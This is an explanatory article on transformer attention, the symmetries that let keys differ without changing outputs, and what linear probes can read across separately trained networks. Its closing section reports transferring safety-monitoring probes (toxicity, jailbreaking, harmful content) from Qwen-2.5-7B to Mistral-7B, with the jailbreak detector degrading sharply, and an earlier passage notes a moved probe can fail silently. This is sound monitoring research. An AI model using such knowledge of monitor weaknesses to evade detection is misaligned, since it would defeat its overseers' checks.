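# Probing for shared structure in trained attention networks with different internal geometry

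## Attention, keys and probes: the background

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and moves information between them by an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. Training sets the network's weights through many small corrections, and nobody chooses what the finished weights will encode. Two transformers can therefore learn the same task and behave alike but differ internally. How much they have in common internally matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do from their internal computations, but the answer depends heavily on how similarity is defined.

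### One attention head, step by step

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer), and every layer adds an update to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing itself; layers communicate by reading from it and writing to it. The components that write to it are multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately, so only attention heads can carry information from one token to another.

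A head works in a smaller space than the residual stream. In the original design each layer ran eight heads side by side, each with 64 dimensions. Write xᵢ for the residual-stream vector at position i. The head has three learned matrices and multiplies every token's vector by each of them:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

These are the token's query, key and value. The head compares queries with keys to settle where to attend, and the values carry what it then copies. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), which the head divides by the square root of the key dimension dₖ:

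sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so with 64 dimensions a typical score would be around 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax, the next step, into a region where training signals almost vanish. Dividing the scores by √dₖ, which is 8 here, brings their standard deviation back to 1.

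The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

In a language model, which predicts the next token, the head first sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Those positions get zero weight, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The resulting table of weights A, with one row per token, is the head's attention pattern. The head then computes the weighted sum of values rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, multiplies it by a fourth matrix W_O to return it to the larger space, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

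Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, analysed a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally once and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". A shortened version has four tokens: Aunt, Sally, waved, Aunt. A useful head at the last position would attend to "Sally", the token that followed "Aunt" the first time. Elhage and colleagues call this type of head an induction head. Suppose that its keys have four dimensions and that the last token's query has dot products of 0, 6, 0 and 2 with the four keys. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 0, 3, 0 and 1, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.04, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.11, so most of what the head copies is the value of "Sally". (Without the division, the weight on "Sally" would have been 0.98.) This works only if the key at "Sally" encodes that the previous token was "Aunt", which is information an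 earlier head must have put there.

Two features of the arithmetic matter for comparing networks. First, where a head attends is separable from what it copies, as Elhage and colleagues stress. W_Q and W_K determine the attention pattern, while W_V and W_O determine the content copied, so two heads with identical patterns may copy different things. Second, the key is only an intermediate result in the product inside the score, xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ. The head's behaviour depends on keys only through their dot products with queries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains how W_Q and W_K can be changed together so that every key changes but no output does. A head's key geometry, meaning the lengths, angles and directions of its key vectors in its own coordinates, therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

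The formulas describe the plain version of attention. Many current models use rotary position encodings, which alter the query and key maps according to a token's position, so the score also depends on the positions of the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues note that, in every version, a score alone does not explain a weight, because the weight also depends on the other scores in the row. Adding the same constant to every score in a row, for example, leaves the weights unchanged.

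### What a random seed changes

Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. The seed is the number from which the training program generates these random choices. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the seed determines a language model's initial weights and the contents of its batches (the groups of text it processes between one weight update and the next), while the architecture, dataset and training settings stay fixed. The program shuffles whole documents before packing them into training sequences, so changing the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. Experimenters can also vary the initial weights and the data order separately, so it helps to check which of them a given comparison varied.

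Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Different hardware or software may add up the same corrections in a different order, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) points out that the tiny numerical discrepancies can accumulate over a long training run, even when the models have the same initial weights, data order and nominal settings.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Two instances that differ only in their random seed are about as similar as distinct instances can be, so they are the natural place to begin a comparison. Even then, heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 3 in one network to do the same job as head 3 in the other. Anyone comparing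 keys between the two networks first has to decide which heads to compare.

### Linear probes

Activations are the vectors that a network computes on the way to its output, keys and residual-stream vectors included. They come without labels. To find out whether they contain a given property of the input, researchers fit a small separate model that predicts the property from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these models probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The network stays frozen throughout, and only the probe learns. A linear probe has the form

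ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the activation vector, W and b are the numbers to fit, and ŷ is the prediction. The function g is the identity when the property is a quantity, and a softmax when it is a category. For a yes-or-no property the whole thing reduces to one direction w and a threshold: the probe's output is "yes" when w · h + b is above zero. A probe on 64-dimensional keys for the property "the previous token was *Aunt*" would have 65 adjustable numbers.

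A probe with enough adjustable numbers and few enough training examples can memorise their labels. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used to fit the probe. High held-out accuracy means that the property is linearly decodable, meaning that some direction in the activation space separates inputs with the property from inputs without it, including new inputs from the same source. Accuracy has to be judged against a baseline, because if nine tokens in ten lack the property, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. A good score should also beat controls such as a probe fitted to random labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes the related point that the score depends on the combination of network, probe and probing dataset, so it does not measure the network alone.

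A sufficiently powerful probe can recover almost anything that the activations determine, including properties that it has to work out for itself. A linear probe finds less, but what it finds is closer to what the rest of the network could pick up, since attention heads also read the residual stream through matrix multiplications. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between present and usable information by printing the raw bytes of a lion photograph beside the photograph. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person in the savannah. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes linear decoding as a test of whether information is in a usable format, and distinguishes this from whether the system uses it.

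A probe is trained separately from the network, so its success doesn't show that anything downstream depends on the direction it found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations may well contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. If a linear probe fails, the property may be missing, or it may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes to generate causal hypotheses about a network and interventions to confirm them.

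### Same geometry, same information, same mechanism

People who say that two networks have "learned the same thing" may mean any of three claims.

Shared structure between two attention heads may mean that their geometry is the same. For keys, this means that the vectors have the same lengths, angles and directions in both heads. The match can also be partial. Applying the same rotation to every key preserves the lengths and the angles between keys but changes their directions, so anyone who claims that two geometries match has to state which differences they are ignoring.

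Two networks share information about a property if a decoder can recover that property from each of them. The decoders may differ completely. A claim of shared information always concerns a named property. For example, a decoder might recover the previous token from both of two sets of keys, but the token's position in the sentence from only one.

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Two networks share a mechanism if the same causal steps lead from input to output in both, so matching interventions have matching effects. If erasing the trace of "Aunt" from the key at "Sally" stops one network from completing the name, the corresponding erasure should also stop the other.

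If two sets of keys differ only by a rotation, a suitably rotated probe can read from one set whatever a linear probe can read from the other. Networks that share a mechanism must also share some information, because both must contain the quantities that the common steps pass along, though perhaps not in linear form. However, finding the same information in two networks does not show that they share a mechanism.

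Two attention networks can perform a task equally well and contain the same information, yet differ in how they encode it and whether they use it. A probe trained separately on each network may recover the information from both, even when comparing their internal representations directly shows no similarity. One network may rely on this information to perform the task while the other does not, in which case removing it from both would impair only the first. Task performance and probe accuracy alone would not reveal these differences.

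Researchers do not always distinguish these claims. Many hold some version of universality, the hypothesis that independently trained networks develop similar internal structures, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the field has no clear definition of which structures should be similar or at what level of abstraction. Barez and colleagues separate a strong form, in which the representations themselves converge, from a weak one, in which networks run the same algorithms on information they encode differently. Trott distinguishes five ways in which two networks' components may correspond: in function, in position within the network, in when they emerge during training, in how they connect to other components, or in the region of weight or activation space they occupy. Only the last is close to geometry. Function and connection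 are closer to mechanism, although heads in two networks can both meet a functional definition, such as "attends to the previous token", while their outputs play different roles.

### Why it matters whether anything is shared

Interpretability research is slow and is done on particular networks. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), universality would let researchers apply findings from one model to others with a fraction of the effort, and let developers work out safety techniques on small, tractable models before using them on the largest. Trott worries that researchers want conclusions about language models in general but study only one or two, with no agreed reason for extending their findings to the rest.

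Different kinds of findings need different conditions to transfer from one network to another. A fitted probe is a list of numbers in one network's coordinates. So is a feature dictionary, a large set of directions that researchers use to break activations into recognisable parts. Either can be used unchanged on a second network only if the two networks' geometry matches. Otherwise, researchers need a map between the two sets of coordinates. The method for fitting a probe transfers more easily, since anyone with labelled examples can fit a new probe wherever the information is present. A circuit, the set of components and connections by which a network produces some behaviour, explains a second network only if both networks share the mechanism.

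A probe moved from one network to another can fail without any visible error. Suppose a developer fits a probe to flag a worrying property in one network, then applies it to the keys of a newly trained one. The probe's direction w and the new keys each have 64 numbers, so their dot product still gives a score. But w may be meaningless in the new network's coordinates, and the developer can't tell this from the score.

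## Why networks that do the same job can have different keys

A head's keys affect its output only through their dot products with the queries, so two networks can compute exactly the same function with keys that differ in length and in the angles between them. Separately trained networks may also differ in ways that no change of coordinates can undo.

### Changing every key without changing an output

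Write queries and keys as rows of numbers, so that matrices multiply them from the right, and choose any invertible matrix A. Replace every query q by qA and every key k by kA⁻ᵀ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product becomes

(qA)(kA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = qAA⁻¹kᵀ = qkᵀ

The two changes cancel for every query and key. Building them into W_Q and W_K once applies them to all inputs. Researchers call this a reparameterisation, a change of internal coordinates that the network undoes elsewhere, so every output stays the same.

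For example, let A have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Then A⁻ᵀ has the rows (½, 0) and (−½, 1). The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 0 when they are at right angles. A head with one query and two keys changes as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 2) | (2, 3) |
| First key | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second key | (1, −3) | (2, −3) |
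| Scores, before scaling | 5 and −5 | 5 and −5 |
| Lengths of the keys | 3.16 and 3.16 | 1.41 and 3.61 |
| Cosine between the keys | 0 | −0.20 |

The head's attention is unchanged, but the two keys are no longer perpendicular or equal in length. Another choice of A could give them any lengths and any angle strictly between 0° and 180°. Some relations between keys hold under every A. For example, a key that is the sum of two others remains their sum.

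Adding the same vector c to every key also leaves the attention weights unchanged. It adds q · c to every score for a query q, and the softmax gives the same weights when a constant is added to every score in a row. With c = (−1, 3), the original keys (3, 1) and (1, −3) become (2, 4) and (0, 0). The scores are now 10 and 0, still 10 apart. A network can make this shift if its heads add a learned constant, called a bias, to their keys and it does not use rotary encoding.

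Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the lengths of keys and the cosines between them are not properties of the function a model computes. They discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between keys in the same head. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they argue that two models with identical outputs could discard different tokens, so the cosines can't by themselves explain the computation. This objection doesn't apply to the residual stream, because the change from A happens entirely inside the head.

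Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its key geometry is a fact about that network, but they ask anyone who wants to generalise to show first that the geometry recurs across seeds and training runs. It might well recur, because training does not treat all equivalent weights alike. For example, many training programs penalise large weights, which favours some coordinates over others. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) also points out that multiplying W_Q by a number and dividing W_K by it rescales their gradients (the corrections that training computes) in opposite directions. Two equivalent networks can therefore diverge if training continues.

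### What rotary encoding takes away

Rotary position encoding removes most of this freedom. It splits a head's dimensions into pairs and treats each pair as a plane. Before comparing a query with a key, the head rotates both in every plane by angles proportional to their tokens' positions, with a different rate for each plane. The dot product becomes qR(Δ)kᵀ, where Δ is the distance between the two tokens and R(Δ) applies all the rotations.

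After the change of coordinates, the attention score would be qAR(Δ)A⁻¹kᵀ. Because R(Δ) is between A and A⁻¹, A and A⁻¹ cancel at every distance only if A commutes with the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this restricts A to one rotation and one scaling in each plane. A head with 64 dimensions has 32 planes, so the number of adjustable quantities falls from 4,096 to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which searches for coordinates that make a model easier to store at low precision, considers only rotations, leaving 32 angles for such a head, too few to be useful for that purpose.

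The remaining freedom can still change the cosines between keys. For example, a head with four dimensions has two planes, and the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are at right angles. If we multiply the first two entries of every key by 3 and divide the first two entries of every query by 3, no score changes at any distance, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.8. Only a head with a single plane would keep all its cosines, because rotating a plane and scaling it evenly preserves angles.

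Adding a constant vector to every key no longer works in general, because the amount it adds to a score now depends on the distance between the tokens. In some models, several query heads share one set of keys, a design called grouped-query attention. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that these models keep one such freedom per group of heads.

### Head order and the residual stream

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads along with their weights doesn't change the layer's output. Eight heads have 40,320 possible orders, and each layer can use a different one. The values have a symmetry like that of the keys. Zhao and colleagues explain that the inverse change to W_O cancels an invertible change to a head's values.

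For a single attention layer without biases, this list is complete. Tran and colleagues prove that if two such layers with rotary encoding give the same output for every input, they differ only in the order of their heads and in the coordinate changes allowed inside each head. An earlier theorem, which they restate, covers layers without rotary encoding. Both theorems assume that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer compare tokens in the same way. Almost all possible weights meet these conditions.

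The residual stream can also be rotated without changing what the network computes. Transformers normalise the stream's vectors before each layer reads them, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides each vector by a measure of its size. Rotating a vector doesn't change its size. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to rotate the whole stream and compensate in every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, after first rewriting LayerNorm, an older method, in terms of RMSNorm. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that all layers must share one rotation, because the stream carries earlier vectors forward unchanged. The rotation changes which directions in the stream a head reads, but not the head's keys, because W_K absorbs it.

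Van Nierop also counts the independent directions in which a model's weights can change without affecting its outputs. GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, has about 1.47 million such directions, about 590,000 of which involve queries and keys. The count for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA is 201 million, but the formula ignores the rotary encoding that LLaMA uses. Allowing for it reduces the count to roughly 118 million. These counts are small relative to the number of parameters, but the directions affect the keys of every head.

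### What stays fixed

Quantities that survive these changes are a better basis for comparing heads. Returning to the column notation of the score xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ, the main one is the query-key product

G = W_QᵀW_K

The product G has a row and a column for each dimension of the residual stream, and any A cancels inside it. With rotary encoding, there is one such product for each distance Δ, G(Δ) = W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K. Rotating the residual stream does change the entries of G, so comparing two networks' products entry by entry makes sense only after aligning their residual streams.

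Attention patterns can be compared without such alignment, because they stay the same under the changes inside a head, the rotation of the stream and the constant shift of the keys. However, they describe a head's behaviour only on the inputs tested, and they do not show what the head copies.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows how an observer could recover the fixed quantities from a layer's outputs. (Its "probes" are test inputs, unrelated to linear probes.) Suppose the layer has one head and a full-rank value-output product. Given a single token, the head must attend to it with weight 1, so the observer can work out the value-output product from a set of one-token inputs. The observer can then use that product to recover the attention weights from the output on a longer input. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights in the same row is the difference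 between their scores, and enough of these differences determine G. The observer cannot recover the keys, because every choice of A gives the same outputs.

The query-key product can also predict something about what a head does. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much a head's product varies with distance:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

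Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's context length. Rotating the residual stream leaves these sums unchanged, so ρ can be compared between networks without aligning them. A head with ρ = 0 has scores that do not depend on distance at any of the Δ values in the average.

Induction heads attend to matching content wherever it occurs, so they should have low ρ. Bento computed ρ from the weights of four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, then measured how strongly each head behaved like an induction head on repeated random sequences. The rank correlation between the two was negative in every model, from −0.55 to −0.74. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the ten strongest induction heads were all among the 7% of heads with the lowest ρ. In Mistral-7B, they were all among the lowest 30%, so ρ only narrows the search for induction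 heads in that model.

A head can have low ρ without being an induction head, and a head with high ρ may still ignore position on a given input. Bento therefore describes ρ as a measure of what a head can do. One weakness of ρ is that it responds to changes in G that only add a constant to every score in a row, which have no effect on attention. Weight penalties in training probably keep such changes small.

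### When equal outputs force matching representations

If the outputs of two networks agree, we can say precisely what their last layers must have in common. A language model takes the dot product of its final vector f(x) with a learned vector g(y) for each possible next token y, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates an identifiability theorem for models of this form. Suppose two models have final vectors of the same dimension M and give every token the same probability after every input. Suppose also that the first model meets a diversity condition: there are M inputs whose final vectors are linearly independent after subtracting the final vector of a reference input, and M tokens whose output vectors are linearly independent after subtracting the output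 vector of a reference token. (Vectors are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others.) Then a single invertible matrix B satisfies f(x) = Bf′(x) for every input x, where f(x) and f′(x) are the final vectors of the first and second models.

The main step of the proof is short. With y₀ as the reference token,

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both models. M tokens with independent differences give M equations for the M entries of f(x), so f(x) is a linear function of these log-ratios. The log-ratios are also linear in f′(x), so f(x) is a linear function of f′(x). GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so the diversity condition is easy to satisfy. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a similar theorem and shows that output biases also allow a constant shift between the two representations.

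Networks trained from different seeds never agree exactly, and near agreement guarantees much less about their representations than exact agreement would. Nielsen and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities. They prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the two models' representations.

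The construction starts with a classifier that groups its inputs into clusters, one near each label's output vector. A second model shuffles the labels' positions and moves each cluster along with its label. Cats might be next to dogs in the first model and next to trucks in the second. As the output vectors grow longer, both models put almost all the probability on the correct label and the divergence falls towards zero, but the clusters are still arranged differently.

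The proof of the exact theorem shows how this can happen. It recovers f(x) from log-ratios, some of which involve very improbable labels. Changing a wrong label's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² barely affects the KL divergence but changes the log-ratio by about 14. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version of their theorem, but its error bound depends on the conditioning of the output matrix, which is roughly how much that matrix can shrink differences between final vectors.

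The problem also arises in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found some pairs that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. The problem may affect language models less than classifiers, since language models often spread probability over several plausible tokens, but they still assign most tokens in their vocabulary a probability close to zero.

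Even when two networks have identical outputs, the theorem does not constrain the keys in their middle layers. The proof works because only a dot product and a softmax separate f(x) from the probabilities. A key in a middle layer affects the output through attention weights, MLPs and all the later layers, and many intermediate steps can lead to the same final vector. In the extreme case, a head whose value-output product is zero can have any keys. The theorem of Tran and colleagues does apply to keys, but only if the two attention layers compute the same function, which equal network outputs don't guarantee. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries of a deep model across its layers.

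### How much of the difference is coordinates

One way to test whether trained networks differ mainly in their coordinates is to average the weights of two of them. If they differ only in coordinates, the average should work well once both networks use the same coordinates. The barrier is the extra loss at the worst point on the line between the two sets of weights.

Tran and colleagues retrained only the first attention layer of small six-layer models from new random weights and kept everything else frozen. Matching the order of the heads left between 62% and 91% of the original loss barrier. Also matching the coordinates inside each head left about 7% to 12%. Differences in coordinates therefore accounted for most of the barrier in this setting, but the matching covered values as well as keys, and both versions of the layer had to work with the same frozen layers.

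Results for whole networks conflict. When Tran and colleagues retrained every layer, the barrier disappeared only on small datasets and persisted on large language datasets such as WikiText-103. Theus and colleagues, who also rotated the residual stream, found low-barrier paths between independently trained GPT-2 models, so the barriers that persisted for Tran and colleagues may reflect incomplete alignment. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no way to confirm that an alignment is the best available. A low barrier shows that two aligned networks are compatible enough to average, but not that they are the same network in different coordinates.

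Keys tend to vary mostly along a few directions. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) compared these directions in two copies of a 12-layer Pythia language model trained from different seeds. The top eight directions explained almost the same share of the variation in both copies, differing by at most 0.016 at any layer when the seeds changed the initial weights. But the average angle between the subspaces those directions spanned was large at every layer, whether the seeds changed the initial weights, the data order or both.

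Balasubramanian concludes that training reliably produces the geometry, but that the direction of the subspace is accidental. The matching shares are the kind of evidence Yao and colleagues ask for, because a change of coordinates could have altered them and training apparently did not. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and two sets of keys can match on a single number but otherwise differ. The large angles are harder to interpret. A change of coordinates can turn a subspace a long way, even with rotary encoding, so large angles could occur between two otherwise identical networks. They are equally compatible with networks that store different information. Fitting a rotation between the two seeds' activations can help distinguish these cases.

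### Three ways for keys to differ

When the keys of two networks fail to match, there are three possible explanations, and comparing raw lengths and angles cannot separate them.

The keys may differ only in their coordinates. In that case, each head in one network has a partner in the other, and a single invertible matrix for each pair turns the first head's keys into the second's. Both heads in a pair compare tokens in the same way. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, both would have a key at "Sally" that encodes "Aunt" as the previous token, but with different numbers.

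The networks may instead divide the same work differently among heads and layers. As Theus and colleagues point out, any head can be split into two heads that have the same attention pattern and each write part of the original output. The function stays exactly the same, but the heads no longer pair off one to one. The theorems about single layers exclude this case by assuming that no two heads compare tokens in the same way. Networks can also do the same work in different layers. If one network copies "Aunt" to the position of "Sally" in its second layer and another does so in its fifth, keys in the third layer could record the previous token only in the first network.

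Finally, the networks may use different methods that give the same answers on the task. One might attend to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" earlier, while the other attends to the most recent name. Both would complete the original prompt correctly, but if the text mentioned Uncle Bob after Aunt Sally, the second network would answer "Bob". No change of coordinates or regrouping of heads would make its keys equivalent to the first network's.

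## What a linear probe can read when the keys differ

A change of coordinates can alter the lengths and angles of a head's keys almost arbitrarily, but a linear probe retrained in the new coordinates can still learn to read the same information from them. Separately trained probes can therefore find information that two networks share even when their keys look nothing alike. Probe scores need controls, because probes can also score well for reasons that have little to do with either network.

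### How the probe absorbs the change

Suppose that for the same tokens one network has keys k and another has keys k′ = Mk + c, where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. A probe on the first network computes w · k + b. For the second network, choose

w′ = M⁻ᵀw  b′ = b − w · M⁻¹c

The new score is w′ · k′ + b′ = w · M⁻¹(Mk + c) + b − w · M⁻¹c = w · k + b, so the two probes make the same prediction for every token.

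In the earlier example, the keys (3, 1) and (1, −3) became (1, 1) and (2, −3) while the head's attention stayed the same. A probe with direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 1.5 scores the original keys 3 and 1, so it classifies them as "yes" and "no". It scores the new keys 1 and 2, so both classifications flip. Changing the direction to (2, 1) gives the new keys the original scores of 3 and 1.

Training on labelled examples can find w′ without using M. A linear probe can make the same sets of predictions in the old and new coordinates, so its best achievable accuracy is the same in both. This argument also covers the smaller set of coordinate changes that rotary encoding permits. But it applies only when the keys differ by an invertible affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). If two networks' keys differ in some other way, only an experiment can show whether their probes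 score equally well.

### Where the match stops being exact

Researchers usually fit probes with a penalty on large weights, and the penalty depends on the coordinates. If every key shrinks to a tenth of its length, the weight vector w must become ten times longer to give the same scores, and a penalty on its squared length grows a hundredfold. Rotations don't change the length of w, so they don't cause this problem. Researchers can avoid it by rescaling the keys to vary equally in every direction before fitting the probe.

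Changing the coordinate system can have little effect on how well a penalised linear probe performs. Lee and Kondor applied 20 random affine changes of coordinates to 29-dimensional activations from the small language model Pythia-70m and retrained penalised probes after each one. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The linear probes averaged 0.969, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 across the coordinate systems.

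Sparse probes, which may use only a few coordinates, are much more likely to fail when the coordinates change. The direction (1, 0) in the example uses one coordinate, but its replacement (2, 1) uses both. Lee and Kondor tested this with probes that also use squares and products of coordinates. When they rewrote a full probe of this kind for new coordinates, its predictions changed by less than one part in a billion. A probe limited to the 50 terms that had worked best in the old coordinates did much worse than always guessing the average.

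The match also fails when labelled examples are scarce. With 64-dimensional keys and 40 examples, many directions will usually fit the training labels perfectly, and the fitting program returns one of them, often the shortest. Which direction is shortest depends on the coordinates. Small samples also make scores noisy. Lee and Kondor's probes for detecting toxic text from Mistral-7B's activations averaged 0.685 with 25 labels and 0.912 with 500. With only a few dozen labels, two networks could easily get different scores even if they held the same information.

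If M has no inverse, it loses some information that no probe can recover. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, studied a model with 114 million parameters that compresses each 512-dimensional residual-stream vector into 128 numbers and computes the content part of every head's keys from those. At layer 12, probes identified whether a token referred to a character in the story with 95.5% accuracy both before and after compression. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 73.4% for token identity, and from 37.2% to 21.7% for position, which was divided into 16 bins. In this design, position reaches the keys by a separate route. An ordinary W_K also loses information because it maps the residual stream to a much smaller space, so a failed probe on one head's keys does not show that the network lacks the property.

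### Which probes are stable

Lee and Kondor consider the converse and ask which families of probes can absorb every affine change. Each family they consider consists of all weighted sums of finitely many continuous functions. If f is in the family, then f(Mx + c) must be too, for every invertible M and every c. They prove that, apart from the family containing only the zero function, every family that meets these conditions consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

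Suppose a family of functions of one variable is closed under stretching and shifting the axis. If it contains sin(x), it must also contain sin(2x), sin(3x) and so on, and no finite set of functions can generate them all. If it contains x² instead, stretching gives multiples of x² and shifting gives x² + 2cx + c², so the only other functions it needs are x and the constants.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its requirement that weighted sums of probes stay in the same family. Small neural networks with an affine first layer can also absorb any change of coordinates, but the theorem excludes them because the sum of two such networks may need a larger one. Lee and Kondor impose the requirement to limit how much computation the probe itself can do. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't make polynomials the only stable probes. In their test on Pythia-70m, small neural networks had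 a practical drawback: their AUROC varied widely across coordinate systems, with a mean of 0.848 and a standard deviation of 0.188.

The argument for requiring stability under affine changes comes from the final layer, where two networks with equal outputs must be affinely related. Lee and Kondor accept that middle layers may have other symmetries. For the keys of a plain attention head, the algebra in the previous section leads directly to the same affine changes. Rotary encoding allows fewer changes, so more families of probes are stable. For example, a linear probe that reads only one rotary plane can absorb every permitted change without using the other planes.

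### What a degree-2 probe adds

Some properties depend on a combination of features that no single direction can capture. Lee and Kondor embedded two features, each either +1 or −1, in 64 dimensions and used probes to predict whether the two were equal. Linear probes were 50.1% accurate, while degree-2 probes were 100% accurate because the product of the two features is +1 exactly when they match.

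Subject–verb agreement has the same form. For example, "dogs bark" agrees because both words are plural. Lee and Kondor ran 30 linear probes for grammatical properties on each subject and verb, then trained a second probe on the resulting 60 scores per pair. One version of the second probe was linear, and another, the rank-1 probe, could also multiply one weighted sum of the scores by another. Compared with the linear version, the rank-1 probe raised AUROC from 0.733 to 0.901 on Pythia-70m, from 0.740 to 0.930 on Pythia-160m and from 0.755 to 0.955 on Pythia-410m. A probe with every possible product did worse than the rank-1 probe because it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on training data but no more than 0.872 on test data.

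The degree-2 probe compared the grammatical number of the two words, which the networks encode linearly, so these gains are not evidence that the networks represent agreement. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, to prevent the probe from recognising the sentence, so the networks never processed the two words together. When two networks are compared, a success at degree 2 may likewise mean only that both encode the properties the probe combines.

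### The part of an activation that a set of probes can read

A set of linear probes reads only part of an activation. For example, with probe directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), each probe gives the same score to the keys (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −7), because neither probe uses the third coordinate. A third probe with direction (2, 1, 0) would add no information, since its score is the sum of the other two.

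Lee and Kondor call what remains after discarding such unread directions the probe-visible quotient. In the example it has two dimensions, and the two probe scores can serve as its coordinates. Suppose a second network has five-dimensional keys and its own set of probes, and the two sets can produce exactly the same scores across all inputs. Lee and Kondor prove that an invertible linear map then connects the visible parts of the two networks, whatever the unread directions contain. Two networks can therefore share everything a chosen set of probes can read even if their full activations have different sizes and no invertible map connects them.

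### Moving safety monitors from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor used this idea to move probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B. They trained 11 probes on Qwen's activations, five for the concepts in the table below and six for specific kinds of harm. They then ran about 21,000 texts through both models and, without using labels, fitted a linear regression that predicts the visible part of Qwen's activation from Mistral's activation on the same text. At test time, the regression converts a Mistral activation into Qwen's coordinates, and the Qwen probe scores the result. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an untrained Qwen in place of Mistral. They also trained a classifier on weighted counts of words and word pairs, without using a network. The table gives AUROC on held-out texts.

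| Concept | Qwen, own probe | Mistral, moved probe | Untrained Qwen, moved probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safety training) | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 | not tested |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

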